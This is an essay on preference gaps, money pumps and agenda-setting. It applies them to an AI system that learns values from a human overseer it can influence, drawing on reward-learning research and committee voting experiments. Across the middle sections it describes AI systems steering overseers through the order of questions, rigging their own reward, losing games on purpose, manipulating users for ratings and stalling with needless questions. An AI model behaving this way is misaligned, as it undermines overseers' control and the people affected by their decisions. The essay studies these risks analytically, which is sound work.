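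An agenda-setter would also need the divided person's choices to be predictable. If she filled the gaps in her preferences at random, no agenda could reliably steer her. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that people's stated preferences change systematically with the presentation, and gives this as a reason not to treat them as complete preferences plus random error. An agenda-setter could use the same regularity to predict how she will fill a gap.

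### Two swaps to a worse option

An agenda-setter can also exploit preference gaps when there is no cycle. Suppose the hospital uses A-plus, a version of rule A that saves one more life and is otherwise the same. The official prefers A-plus to A, but she has a preference gap between each of them and rule C, the lottery.

The system first proposes replacing A-plus with C. She does not prefer A-plus to C, so accepting is permissible. Later it proposes replacing C with A, and accepting is again permissible because she does not prefer C to A. After accepting both, she has A, although she could have kept A-plus by doing nothing. The system never asked her to compare A-plus with A.

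Philosophers call a sequence like this a *money pump*, because the loss is often a small payment. It would not work on someone indifferent between C and A-plus. Since A is slightly worse than A-plus, such a person would prefer C to A and refuse the second swap.

The sequence is less reliable than an agenda built on a cycle. With a cycle, the official's verdicts determine each answer if she chooses sincerely, but here she could refuse either swap without acting against a preference. Gustafsson calls this a *non-forcing* money pump and considers it implausible as a means of exploitation, since the exploiter might get no further than the first trade. A system that could influence how she chooses between options she hasn't ranked, for example by making its proposal the default, would be more likely to succeed.

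If she knows both offers are coming, she can protect herself by refusing the first. Moving to C could leave her with A, which is worse than A-plus, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to A-plus. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this kind of precaution, but he then shows that the precaution can be exploited.

Suppose the hospital uses A, and the system announces four offers it will make in turn, stopping when she accepts one. An extra form makes a rule slightly worse because it delays some treatment.

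| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with one extra form | She gets offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | A with two extra forms | She gets offer 3 | Could go either way |
| 3 | C | She gets offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | C with one extra form | She keeps A | Could go either way |

She works backward. At the last offer she has a gap between A and the worse version of C, so she might end with either. She therefore accepts C at the third offer, because refusing could leave her with the worse version and cannot lead to anything she prefers. At the second offer she has a gap between A with two extra forms and C, so she might choose either. She accepts the first offer, because refusing could leave her with two extra forms instead of one and, again, cannot lead to anything she prefers. Her caution leaves her with one extra form, although she could have kept A unchanged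 by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), several prominent theorists, including Robert Aumann, have denied that rationality requires completeness, while its defenders have often argued that "people, in the end, make choices". That defense is weak, because having to choose does not show that the person has a preference. The official has to sign something even if her preferences are incomplete and she picks arbitrarily.

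Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that people working on AI safety have been wrong to think advanced AI systems will need completeness to avoid such losses. An agent with gaps can instead follow a rule of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The official could follow it too. Once she has swapped A-plus for C, the rule forbids the second swap, from C to A. In the longer sequence, refusing A with one extra form rules out A with two, and later refusing C rules out the worse version of C. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, knowing she will end with either A or C.

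The rule also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she looks ahead. Suppose the rule ruled out Y because she had turned down a better option X, and left her with Z, which she liked less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. If she had looked ahead, she would have seen that giving up X could only lead to something worse, and she would have kept it.

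Gustafsson had objected to making a closely related policy a requirement of rationality. He holds that only the options still open matter. If the official must now choose between C and A, A-plus is gone, and having turned it down gives her no reason to prefer C. I find the objection convincing against a requirement, but less so against a policy she adopts because it prevents a loss without going against her preferences.

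The policy has practical drawbacks. The official has to remember or keep a record of everything she has turned down, and any successor has to inherit that record. The guarantee no longer holds if the system can make offers she did not foresee. For example, if she gives up A-plus for C, and C then turns out to be unworkable, leaving only A and a still worse version of A, the policy forbids both remaining options.

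The policy also makes her later choices depend on the order of the earlier offers. She began with a gap between A and C. After turning down A-plus for C, she must refuse A, just as she would if she preferred C. A system could therefore keep the hospital from adopting A by offering her A-plus when she was likely to pick C. The policy would stop her from ending up with something worse than an option she had turned down, but the system would have helped decide how she filled the gap.

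Complete preferences would remove these problems and another that arises with gambles. Suppose one change to the current rule gains two points on lives and loses one on consent, and another does the reverse. The official has a gap between each change and the current rule. If she values a gamble by its average result, she prefers a coin toss between the two changes to the current rule, because the toss gains an average of half a point on both values. Yet she prefers neither possible result to the current rule. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when gaps are extensive enough, a standard axiom behind this way of valuing gambles conflicts with a plausible principle against such preferences. This is a reason to want complete preferences, but it does not give the official weights she has grounds to accept.

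### Whether the overseer is wronged

When the system leads the official from A-plus to A, or from B to D, she ends up with something worse by her own values, so the harm is easy to identify. It is harder to say what is wrong if the system leads her from A-plus to C and stops. Gustafsson says that merely trading one option for another across a gap need not be against a person's interest.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who used an agenda to steer a flying club's choice of aircraft in the 1970s, raised a similar doubt about groups. They suggested that "subversion" may be an empty notion where no preference exists apart from the procedure. On this view, the system subverts the official's will only if it leads her away from something she wanted more. If she has no preference between A-plus and C, the system has not done this, and any other agenda would have been just as arbitrary.

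Their point rules out the complaint that a different agenda would have left her better off by her own ranking. It is a less persuasive defense of a whole series of decisions. Moving from A-plus to C leaves her no worse off by her own values, and neither does moving from C to A, but the two moves together leave her worse off. A system that checked only its latest proposal against her preferences could therefore clearly harm her through steps that each looked harmless.

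The doubt also applies only if she really has a gap in her preferences. If she would have formed a preference after an afternoon's thought, a system that got her signature that morning has led her away from it. The two cases may look the same from the outside, and a system that benefits from a quick decision has little reason to check which one applies.

Even with a real gap, her autonomy may be at stake. People often face careers or places to live that they cannot rank, and they usually still want to choose for themselves. Someone who secretly arranged for a friend to take one of two such jobs could not fully excuse it by pointing out that the friend did not prefer the other. Levi's account helps explain why. The son who joins the Resistance still has reasons to stay with his mother, and how he acts on conflicting reasons is part of how he conducts his life. The argument is weaker when people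 do not care about making the choice themselves. An official who would happily have tossed a coin between A-plus and C has lost little if the layout of a page determined her choice.

Her patients may have lost a good deal more. Some of them would get the treatment under A-plus and miss it under C, and those patients do prefer A-plus. The official's lack of a preference shows only that neither rule is worse by her values, not that the steering harmed nobody. The hospital also gave the decision to her, and she can be asked to justify it and can be replaced. If the system in effect chooses the rule, patients who object will be questioning someone who did not choose it.

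The legitimacy concern grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a hundred officials at different hospitals each have a gap between A and C, and would split about evenly if left alone. If the same system tips them all towards C, none ends up with a worse rule by her own values, but the system has set policy at a hundred hospitals. Tossing a coin at each hospital would be just as arbitrary for each official but would not give any one party that power.

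The agenda-setter's own interest can add a separate wrong. An employee who chooses between two equally good suppliers and secretly takes a payment from one of them wrongs the employer, who trusted the employee to choose on the employer's behalf. If the hospital's system, or the company that built it, gains when officials choose C, then steering them to C misuses their trust in the same way. If nobody gains and the order came from an old form, nobody has misused their trust in this way, although the patients and the hospital may still want a person to have made the decision.

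## Models of an AI that learns values from a person it can influence

An AI system could gain from steering the official even if its only goal were to give her what she wants. Suppose it learns which rule she wants from her answers, then earns a score for how well it carries out her choice. If rule A is the easiest to carry out well, the system scores highest when she chooses A, so it has an incentive to order its questions in a way that leads her to A.

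In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when such an incentive arises. They studied a learner that acts to score well while it is still learning its *reward function*, the rule that scores its results. Engineers often have a system learn its reward function from people because a hand-written one tends to reward shortcuts that nobody intended. But a system that acts while it learns may be able to influence people's answers, and those answers affect its score.

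### The child and the two parents

In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The child earns 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because banking is easier to achieve. The child decides only which parent to ask, and how much that decision matters depends on what the child believes about the parents.

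| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Would the other parent have answered differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Never |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Half the time |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Always |

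If the parents agree, the child asks about a fact that was already settled, and Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process *uninfluenceable*. If the parents answer independently, the process is *unriggable*, meaning that its expected result is the same whatever the learner does. It is still influenceable, because when the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the goal. If the child knows that they disagree and how, the process is *riggable*, because the child picks the goal by picking a parent and learns nothing from the answer.

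An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

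### The definitions in symbols

Let *h* be the complete history of what the learner does and observes, and let P(R | h, ρ) be the probability that the learning process ρ assigns to reward function R after that history. The environment μ includes what each parent would answer. The learner starts with a belief ξ about μ and follows a policy, or plan of action, π.

The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every R and h:

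P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The learner's actions can change which evidence it sees about μ, but they cannot change μ or η.

For unriggability, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the expected value

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

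The example of the independent parents shows how a process can meet the second definition and fail the first. In the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so η would have to give banking a probability of 1. A child who asks the father in the same environment becomes certain of medicine, so η would also have to give banking a probability of 0, and no fixed rule can assign both probabilities.

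Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that makes the same predictions about what the learner will observe and has the same average reward function after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments, and its reward functions can look odd. For the independent parents, one such process uses an even mixture of the two goals if the parents would disagree, and one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both would say banker. A child who has heard "banker" from the mother does not know which of these two reward functions applies, and their average is the banker's reward.

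Learners with the same average reward functions have the same best policy, so the chess agent also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that deliberately loses its games. Being uninfluenceable therefore guarantees only that the learner cannot change its goal, and whether that goal is sensible depends on the rule η.

### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose that asking the mother also takes 1 point off the child's score, whichever career the child ends up with. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her to get the easier goal, because 10 minus 1 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both goals, since the penalty lowers a banker's score from 10 to 9 and a doctor's from 1 to 0.

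Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its reward functions would make the learner's best policy certain to do worse than another policy under every reward function it might learn. The relabeling changes what the goals reward but not how the learner's actions affect which goal it gets. A riggable learner may therefore never accept such a loss, because its actual rewards may not make the loss worthwhile.

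At the hospital, the system might delay treatment by asking the official extra questions that lead to rule A. The delay would be bad for survival, the sickest patients and those who had consented, but the system could still benefit overall if A was much easier to carry out.

### Two ways of questioning one official

Armstrong and colleagues' mathematics requires only that different questions can get different answers, so the two parents in their model can also stand for two ways of questioning the official. This is an interpretation of their model, not one of their results, and they do not discuss a single person with conflicting values.

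On this reading, an official with a settled ranking is like parents who agree, because every order of questions leads to the same rule. An official who fills her preference gaps at random is like parents who answer independently. An official with a known cycle in her preferences is like parents who are known to disagree, because the system can choose the rule by choosing the order of questions.

The definition of riggable includes the learner's beliefs, so the same official can be riggable for one system and unriggable for another. A system that has never dealt with her may think each order is equally likely to produce each rule, so it expects no gain from choosing the order. Once it has seen enough of her decisions to predict the result of each order, it can choose the rule by choosing the order.

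The comparison is weakest where the parents' answers reflect a fact, such as which career would suit the child. If the official's conflict is truly unresolved, there may be no fact about which rule she wants, and someone has to decide in advance what the system should conclude when two ways of asking her give different answers. One option is the even mixture in the partial converse, but for the official that would amount to a fixed set of weights, which she lacks.

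Some experimental evidence suggests that the wording of the question affects what a system learns. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how a simple delivery game was scored and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Three groups of nine people were each asked a different question. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which route they preferred, produced a small but statistically significant shift in answers towards the points earned on the route itself. Asking which route reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that was not significant. The reward functions that an algorithm learned from either of these groups' answers produced near-optimal play more often than those it learned from answers to the question about preference.

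The researchers wanted to make the learning more accurate. They gave everyone the same scoring rule, so the experiment did not involve conflicting values, but it shows that a system can learn different things from people who know the same facts and have the same stated goal. In a version of the game with random jumps, another question significantly shifted answers towards a standard it was not meant to promote, so a designer cannot always predict a question's effect.

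### Learning what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, and they illustrate it with an envelope. A system told to maximize whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot affect its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can set its own goal by writing the note itself. The remedy is to refer instead to what someone *would have* written in an hour had nobody turned the system on. The system can still write a note, but doing so gives it no information about its goal.

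In general, the designer chooses a default policy π, and the system pursues the reward function it would have learned by following π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The researchers tested this in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks nobody remains evenly split between the two goals. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct.

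| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Parents answer independently | Asks the father, who is closer, and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
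| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but banking can't become its goal until it hears her say it. It passes up a route that is better under both goals, as we would expect from the theorem on certain loss. In the second case, it avoids asking a question because it knows the answer. It calculates that it earns 4.9, which is half the value of the money minus the penalty for one move. A hospital system with the same design might avoid asking the official about consent if it expected her answer to make its work harder.

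The counterfactual agent does well partly because the default policy defines the correct answer. If the designer had chosen the father as the default, the first agent to reach the money would have been wrong. If an official has cyclic preferences and the default is to ask about B and C first and then A, the correct answer is A. A different default would make it B or C. Under this remedy, whoever writes the default chooses the agenda instead of the system.

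It also makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". An official who is still working out her values would probably want to be able to change her instructions.

### When the person changes

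*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that change how people judge outcomes, whereas with a cycle the system only chooses among the official's fixed verdicts. The paper's model adds a *cognitive state* θ, covering a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual description of the world. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action *a* changes world state *s* and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good in one state and bad in another.

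In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the system turned him into a believer. Showing him the first one lowers the system's score by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him is the best policy over three or more steps. Bob would object to this policy before his conversion but not after it.

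Judging everything by a person's original preferences does not solve the problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original preference makes him a poet and keeps him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them.

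| Objective | Judgments that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current ones at each step | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The ones the person ends with | Earlier objections to the influence do not count |
| Initial reward | The ones the person starts with | It can lock in old preferences or make the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | The ones the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on improving them and can still reward influence |
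| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | It often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | It can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | The designer has to know which set is right |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | It often permits nothing but inaction |

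Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, an objective that accepts a policy only if every reachable reward function rates it at least as high as doing nothing. The aim is then to find an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on. If the official's three values replace Bob's two states, ParetoUD blocks the move from B to D. But it also keeps whichever of A, B and C the hospital started with, as would a requirement that all her values favor any change.

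Planning over a shorter period helps prevent some kinds of influence but not others. A system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it still has a reason to use clickbait, which is rewarded within one step and loses trust only later. Similarly, a system that chose each question without regard to the next could not deliberately save rule A for last, but it could still word the current question to favor A.

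Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and argue that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. They split preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and add a variable for how the system presents information and frames options. In their account, designers and institutions control this variable, while the AI controls its actions on the task. That division fails when the AI writes the list of options, because presenting the options is then one of its actions.

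Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how much the layers conflict over time. A system could meet this limit by talking the official out of one of her values, so it would also have to obey their separate limit on manipulation. They present the framework as a sketch and do not show how to measure these quantities in a real person.

Other recent models allow preferences or norms to change but do not address this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the assistant cannot affect them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers populations rather than individuals and examines how strongly an AI should follow norms that are changing.

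### Which part of a divided person to obey

The essay *The self-unalignment problem* models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns those goals into action. The official's parts could be her three values, and her procedure is to count them. "What she wants" could then mean either the procedure's result or the parts' goals, and the essay argues that most proposals for aligning AI do not specify which.

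Each choice gives the system a different way to influence the person. A system that follows the procedure's output may be able to win more approval by changing the balance between the parts. In the essay's example, someone asks an assistant for help being more productive at work, and the assistant makes them care less about friends, sports and art. A system that follows the parts may overrule the procedure. For example, when asked to book a holiday for a couple, it decides that the user would want to break up after enough reflection, so it books a horrible destination to make them quarrel sooner. The system can influence the official without changing any of her parts, by choosing the agenda.

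One response is to ask her how she wants her conflicts handled. But the essay argues that such higher-order preferences can conflict too, and that a person may have many stable combinations of preferences and preferences about preferences. Which one she reaches could depend on how the system guides her reflection.

People can exploit the same weaknesses. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. Their designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A designer who wants a particular result can ask loaded questions or leave out some possible answers. Designers cannot use society's values to settle these decisions, because the decisions determine what the system takes those values to be. Most of the manipulators in the paper are people, including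 designers, hackers and governments. Making a system uninfluenceable would not stop them, because a system with no control over its questions can still learn a slanted answer if someone else slants the questions.

### How close present training comes to the models

The learner in the parents example knows how likely each answer is and how each would change its reward function, plans accordingly, and acts while it is still learning. Most language models have not met all these conditions. In the standard form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's responses, developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, and the first model then learns to score well on the predictions. While the predictor stays fixed, the first model cannot rig it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually release a model as a static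 artifact, which learns nothing lasting from its users.

The separation is weaker when developers collect new judgments of the model's responses and train again. Carroll and colleagues compare this training to the final-reward objective because people rate a response after it has affected them, which can reward flattery or hiding information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on the messages that users send after a response. Its experiments use recorded conversations, which the new model cannot affect, but if a developer repeated the process with new conversations, the model could influence the messages it is trained on.

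Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has come closer still. In March 2026 it described turning users' reactions into reward signals and releasing an updated model about every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the model learned to put off making edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Training thus affected a real system's choice of when to ask users questions, for reasons unrelated to what it needed to know. This does not show that the model foresaw how users' answers would change its training.

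Manipulation may not require such foresight. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that models learned to manipulate simulated users after repeated training on those users' ratings, although the training method only made highly rated responses more likely. These models influenced their ratings while their objective of getting good ratings stayed fixed, whereas a riggable learner influences which objective it has.

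Both could happen within one conversation. Suppose an assistant offers a user several plans, carries out the one the user picks, and receives a rating for the finished work. The user's pick becomes the assistant's goal, as the parent's answer becomes the child's goal. If one plan is easier to finish well, training on whole conversations would favor lists that lead users to pick it. This would not require the developer to update the assistant after release, or the assistant to plan to influence anyone. Coding agents already offer users such choices, but these papers do not test whether training biases the lists in this way.

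## Committee experiments and the flying club vote

In the early 1970s, a large flying club had to decide which aircraft to buy. One member, the law professor Michael Levine, organized the decision and asked the economist Charles Plott for help. Plott knew the theory of voting order and wanted to try it on a real group. They wrote an agenda meant to lead the club to the fleet Levine liked best, although every member could vote freely.

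In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Levine and Plott explained that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained, and were to choose one by majority vote at a single meeting.

Even 300 fleets would make 44,850 pairs, so the club could hardly compare them two at a time. The agenda instead consisted of questions about the fleet's features, such as how many planes it should have and what the secondary type should be. Each answer ruled out every fleet that lacked the chosen feature. The order of the questions matters because the answers depend on one another. Someone who wants a seventh plane only if it is a particular type may vote for it when the type is still open, and against it once the club has chosen a different type.

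The members voted 14 to 6 for seven planes, but they split 10 to 10 on the secondary type. An agenda-setter who needed a particular type to win that vote could not have counted on it.

The economist Charles Holt later wrote that the club's president wanted a different fleet and repeatedly tried to depart from the agenda, but was out of order each time. An official supervising an AI system usually has more freedom than the president did, because no rule of order stops her from asking for a different question.

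Holt's story also appeared in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, with a correction from Plott. Holt had written that both men were members, that they surveyed the club before designing the agenda, and that the club asked them to resign after they published their method. Plott replied that only Levine was a member, that the survey came afterwards, and that the club congratulated Levine on a job well done. The 1978 article says "we held membership" in the club, so Plott's two accounts differ on whether he was a member.

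The date of the survey matters more. If Plott is right about the date, he and Levine planned the agenda without the complete list of preferences that McKelvey's agenda-setter has, and had to rely on what they already knew about members' opinions.

The questionnaire showed that the club had passed over a Condorcet winner. Members answered it after the decision, which might have changed their opinions. But if they had come to like the chosen fleet more, their answers would have understated the agenda's influence.

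### How a clear favorite can lose

The hospital official could be led to any of three rules because her verdicts formed a cycle. The flying club, however, had a clear favorite, a fleet that a majority preferred to every other, and still didn't choose it. In a series of pairwise votes, sincere voters would have kept that fleet once it came up. But a vote on a feature compares groups of fleets, and the favorite can be in the losing group.

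Suppose three members are choosing among three fleets: six planes of the same type, seven planes of the same type, and seven planes of mixed types.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Seven alike | Six alike | Seven mixed |
| Ben | Seven mixed | Six alike | Seven alike |
| Chloe | Six alike | Seven alike | Seven mixed |

Six alike is the Condorcet winner. Ben and Chloe prefer it to seven alike, and Ana and Chloe prefer it to seven mixed. But suppose the first question is whether to buy six planes or seven, and everyone votes for the number in their favorite fleet. Ana and Ben vote for seven, which eliminates the Condorcet winner. Ana and Chloe then choose seven alike over seven mixed.

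The same thing could happen to one person who decides by counting how many of her values favor each option. If the official's three values ranked three rules in this way, one rule would beat both others, so she would have no cycle. A system could still steer her away from that rule by first asking her to choose between two broad kinds of rule. This would work only if she answered by counting how many of her values have their favorite rule in each group, without considering which rule would win the next choice.

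Agenda influence therefore doesn't require a cycle, so an overseer could be vulnerable to it even if cycles are rare. Grouping the options can be enough to influence the choice, and a long list gives the presenter a good reason to group them.

### Testing agendas on paid committees

The flying club voted under only one agenda, so its vote alone could not show that the agenda caused the result. Levine and Plott therefore tested agendas in the laboratory, using committees of 21 people who had to choose one of five options. Each member received money depending on which option won, a method known as *inducing* preferences. Because the experimenters had set the payoffs, they knew how every member ranked the options and could design an agenda to steer the committee toward a particular one.

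The experimenters tried four agendas, and three produced the intended outcome. If each committee had been equally likely to choose any of the five options, at least three successes in four attempts would happen only about 3% of the time. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence for the agendas' influence, since a popular option has a better than one-in-five chance under most agendas. Four committees are also too few to estimate how often an agenda would work.

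The fourth agenda failed after the committee took a straw vote, an informal vote that did not count. A straw vote can change the result, as the example with three fleets shows. If Ben learns from a straw vote that seven alike will beat seven mixed, he knows that voting for seven planes will lead to the fleet he likes least. He switches to six, and the Condorcet winner wins. Levine and Plott's designs relied on members not knowing enough about one another to look ahead in this way.

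Sincere choice doesn't determine how to vote between two groups of options. Levine and Plott's model includes three rules a member might use. Suppose Ana would receive $10 if the committee chose seven alike, $4 for six alike and nothing for seven mixed.

| Rule | Buying six planes | Buying seven planes | Ana's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the group with the best option | $4 | $10 | Seven |
| Avoid the group with the worst option | $4 | $0 | Six |
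| Choose the group with the higher average | $4 | $5 | Seven |

The model allows members to use different rules and gives each rule a probability, which can be estimated from how people vote. If there were a 50% chance that Ana looked for the best option, a 30% chance that she avoided the worst and a 20% chance that she compared averages, she would vote for seven planes with a probability of 70%. The same calculation for every member gives the chance that a majority will vote the way the agenda-setter needs. Multiplying these chances across the series of questions gives the strength of the agenda, which is the probability that it will produce the target outcome.

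A large committee makes this easier for the agenda-setter because unexpected votes by individual members tend to cancel out. The table below assumes three questions in a row and independent votes.

| Chance that one person gives the needed answer | Chance that 21 people give three needed majorities | Chance that one person gives three needed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 60% | 56% | 22% |
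| 70% | 92% | 34% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 73% |

An agenda that is nearly certain to steer a committee could thus fail two times in three with a single official, even if her answers were as predictable as each committee member's. To steer her reliably, a system would need to know her much better than Levine and Plott knew their participants. But a system that dealt with many officials would not have to succeed with each of them. If each answer were 70% predictable, it would still raise the share of officials who reached its target from about 13% to 34%.

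### Discussion, favors and subcommittees

The straw vote suggests that committees can resist an agenda by sharing information, and experiments on discussion give this some support. In a 2011 study described in Caltech's history of its experimental economics, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared committees that voted under different rules. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, but letting members talk before voting shrank the differences considerably and made decisions more efficient. The experiment varied the voting rule, not the order of questions, so it is only indirect evidence about agendas.

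An official who decides alone cannot hold a straw vote, but she could ask herself how she would answer the later questions before she answers the first. This would help only if she knew what those questions were and predicted her answers correctly.

Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested a method that keeps the members of a committee apart. An administrator wants a group of ten people to choose a particular option out of fifteen. The administrator knows something about their preferences but cannot remove options or pay for votes.

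The administrator divides the group into two subcommittees and decides which members and which options go to each. Each subcommittee chooses one of its options by majority vote, and then all ten people choose between the two winners. To get the target chosen, the administrator gives it to a subcommittee whose members will prefer it to their other options. The administrator must also set up the second subcommittee so that it chooses something the full group likes less than the target. The administrator also names the chairs and sets the default option for each subcommittee if it can't agree on another.

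The group tended to choose the target, and participants thought the procedure was fair. Plott and Merlob wanted a design that would seem fair even if members would have strongly rejected it had they known its purpose. They suggest that it may succeed only if people are kept unaware of that purpose. The participants' approval is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered them. Similarly, an official's satisfaction with how an AI system presented her options would be poor evidence that the system hadn't steered her.

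The design also resembles how a system might prepare a decision for her. It could sort fifteen options into two sets, ask her to pick the best of each, and then ask her to choose between those two. She would have considered every option and might reasonably feel she had been thorough. But if she used one consistent ranking throughout, she would end with her favorite however the system sorted the options. Plott and Merlob's administrator can put different people on each subcommittee. To influence her choice through the sorting, a system would have to get her to apply different values to each set, for instance by sorting the first under "medical need" and the second under "patient choice".

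The order of votes can also matter when the issues are unrelated. In *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote in sequence on three independent bills. Members who cared only about their own payoffs would have rejected all three, but members could support a bill they disliked and hope that someone would return the favor later. Favors could be returned only on bills that had not yet come up, so the person who set the order had power. Agenda-setters used that power when they arranged the bills but were rather generous in their own votes, and members who benefited from the order supported the agenda-setters more often.

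The official might feel that she ought to favor consent in a third decision after putting lives ahead of it in the first two. If so, a system could influence an important decision by choosing which decisions came before it, even though they were all separate. The experiment doesn't test this, because its members were repaying other people rather than balancing their own values.

Some voting methods seem to leave a chair with less to gain from controlling the order of votes. Casella (2011) gave each voter one bonus vote that they could add to their regular vote on any one proposal, so voters could show which proposal mattered most to them. The chair's control of the order then made little difference to the results. This fits the earlier finding that an official who weighs her values is harder to steer than one who only counts them, but a single bonus vote expresses much less than a full set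 of weights.

### Committees without a majority winner

The chaos theorems leave open how groups without a Condorcet winner usually behave. Morris Fiorina and Plott studied this question experimentally in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). They gave five-person committees induced preferences and little formal procedure, then compared their decisions with the predictions of 16 models from economics, psychology, sociology and other fields.

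Hersch and Houser recount in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott* that Fiorina and Plott expected the formal models to fail but changed their minds after a few pilot experiments. The most accurate model predicted that a committee would choose an option in the *core*, the set of options that no majority would replace with something else. In these experiments, the core was the Condorcet winner, if there was one. When the core was empty, the results were still quite regular and didn't scatter across the space of options.

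The results from those committees show that an empty core doesn't by itself make a group's decisions erratic. An official with cyclic verdicts might likewise choose quite predictably if nobody arranged her questions with a target in mind. But the committees had no agenda-setter trying to lead them to an extreme, so the results don't show that such an attempt would fail.

Each of Fiorina and Plott's committees made a single decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann used two of their preference sets but had the same committees decide repeatedly. The committees' choices moved away from the core as the experiment went on, even though nobody's payoffs had changed. An empty core still made no noticeable difference to stability.

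Fiorina and Plott noted that members might behave differently if they expected more decisions, because each decision would be part of a larger game. People who meet many times can take turns, punish one another or settle on a compromise. An overseer who approves an AI system's work every day also makes a long series of decisions, so single-decision experiments may overstate how firmly she would keep to her favorite option.

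### Riker's cycles and Mackie's objections

Political scientists have also argued about whether politicians exploit cycles in real legislatures. William Riker thought they did. His book *The Art of Political Manipulation* has a chapter on the flying club, alongside chapters on Abraham Lincoln's debates with Stephen Douglas and on Gouverneur Morris at the Philadelphia Convention.

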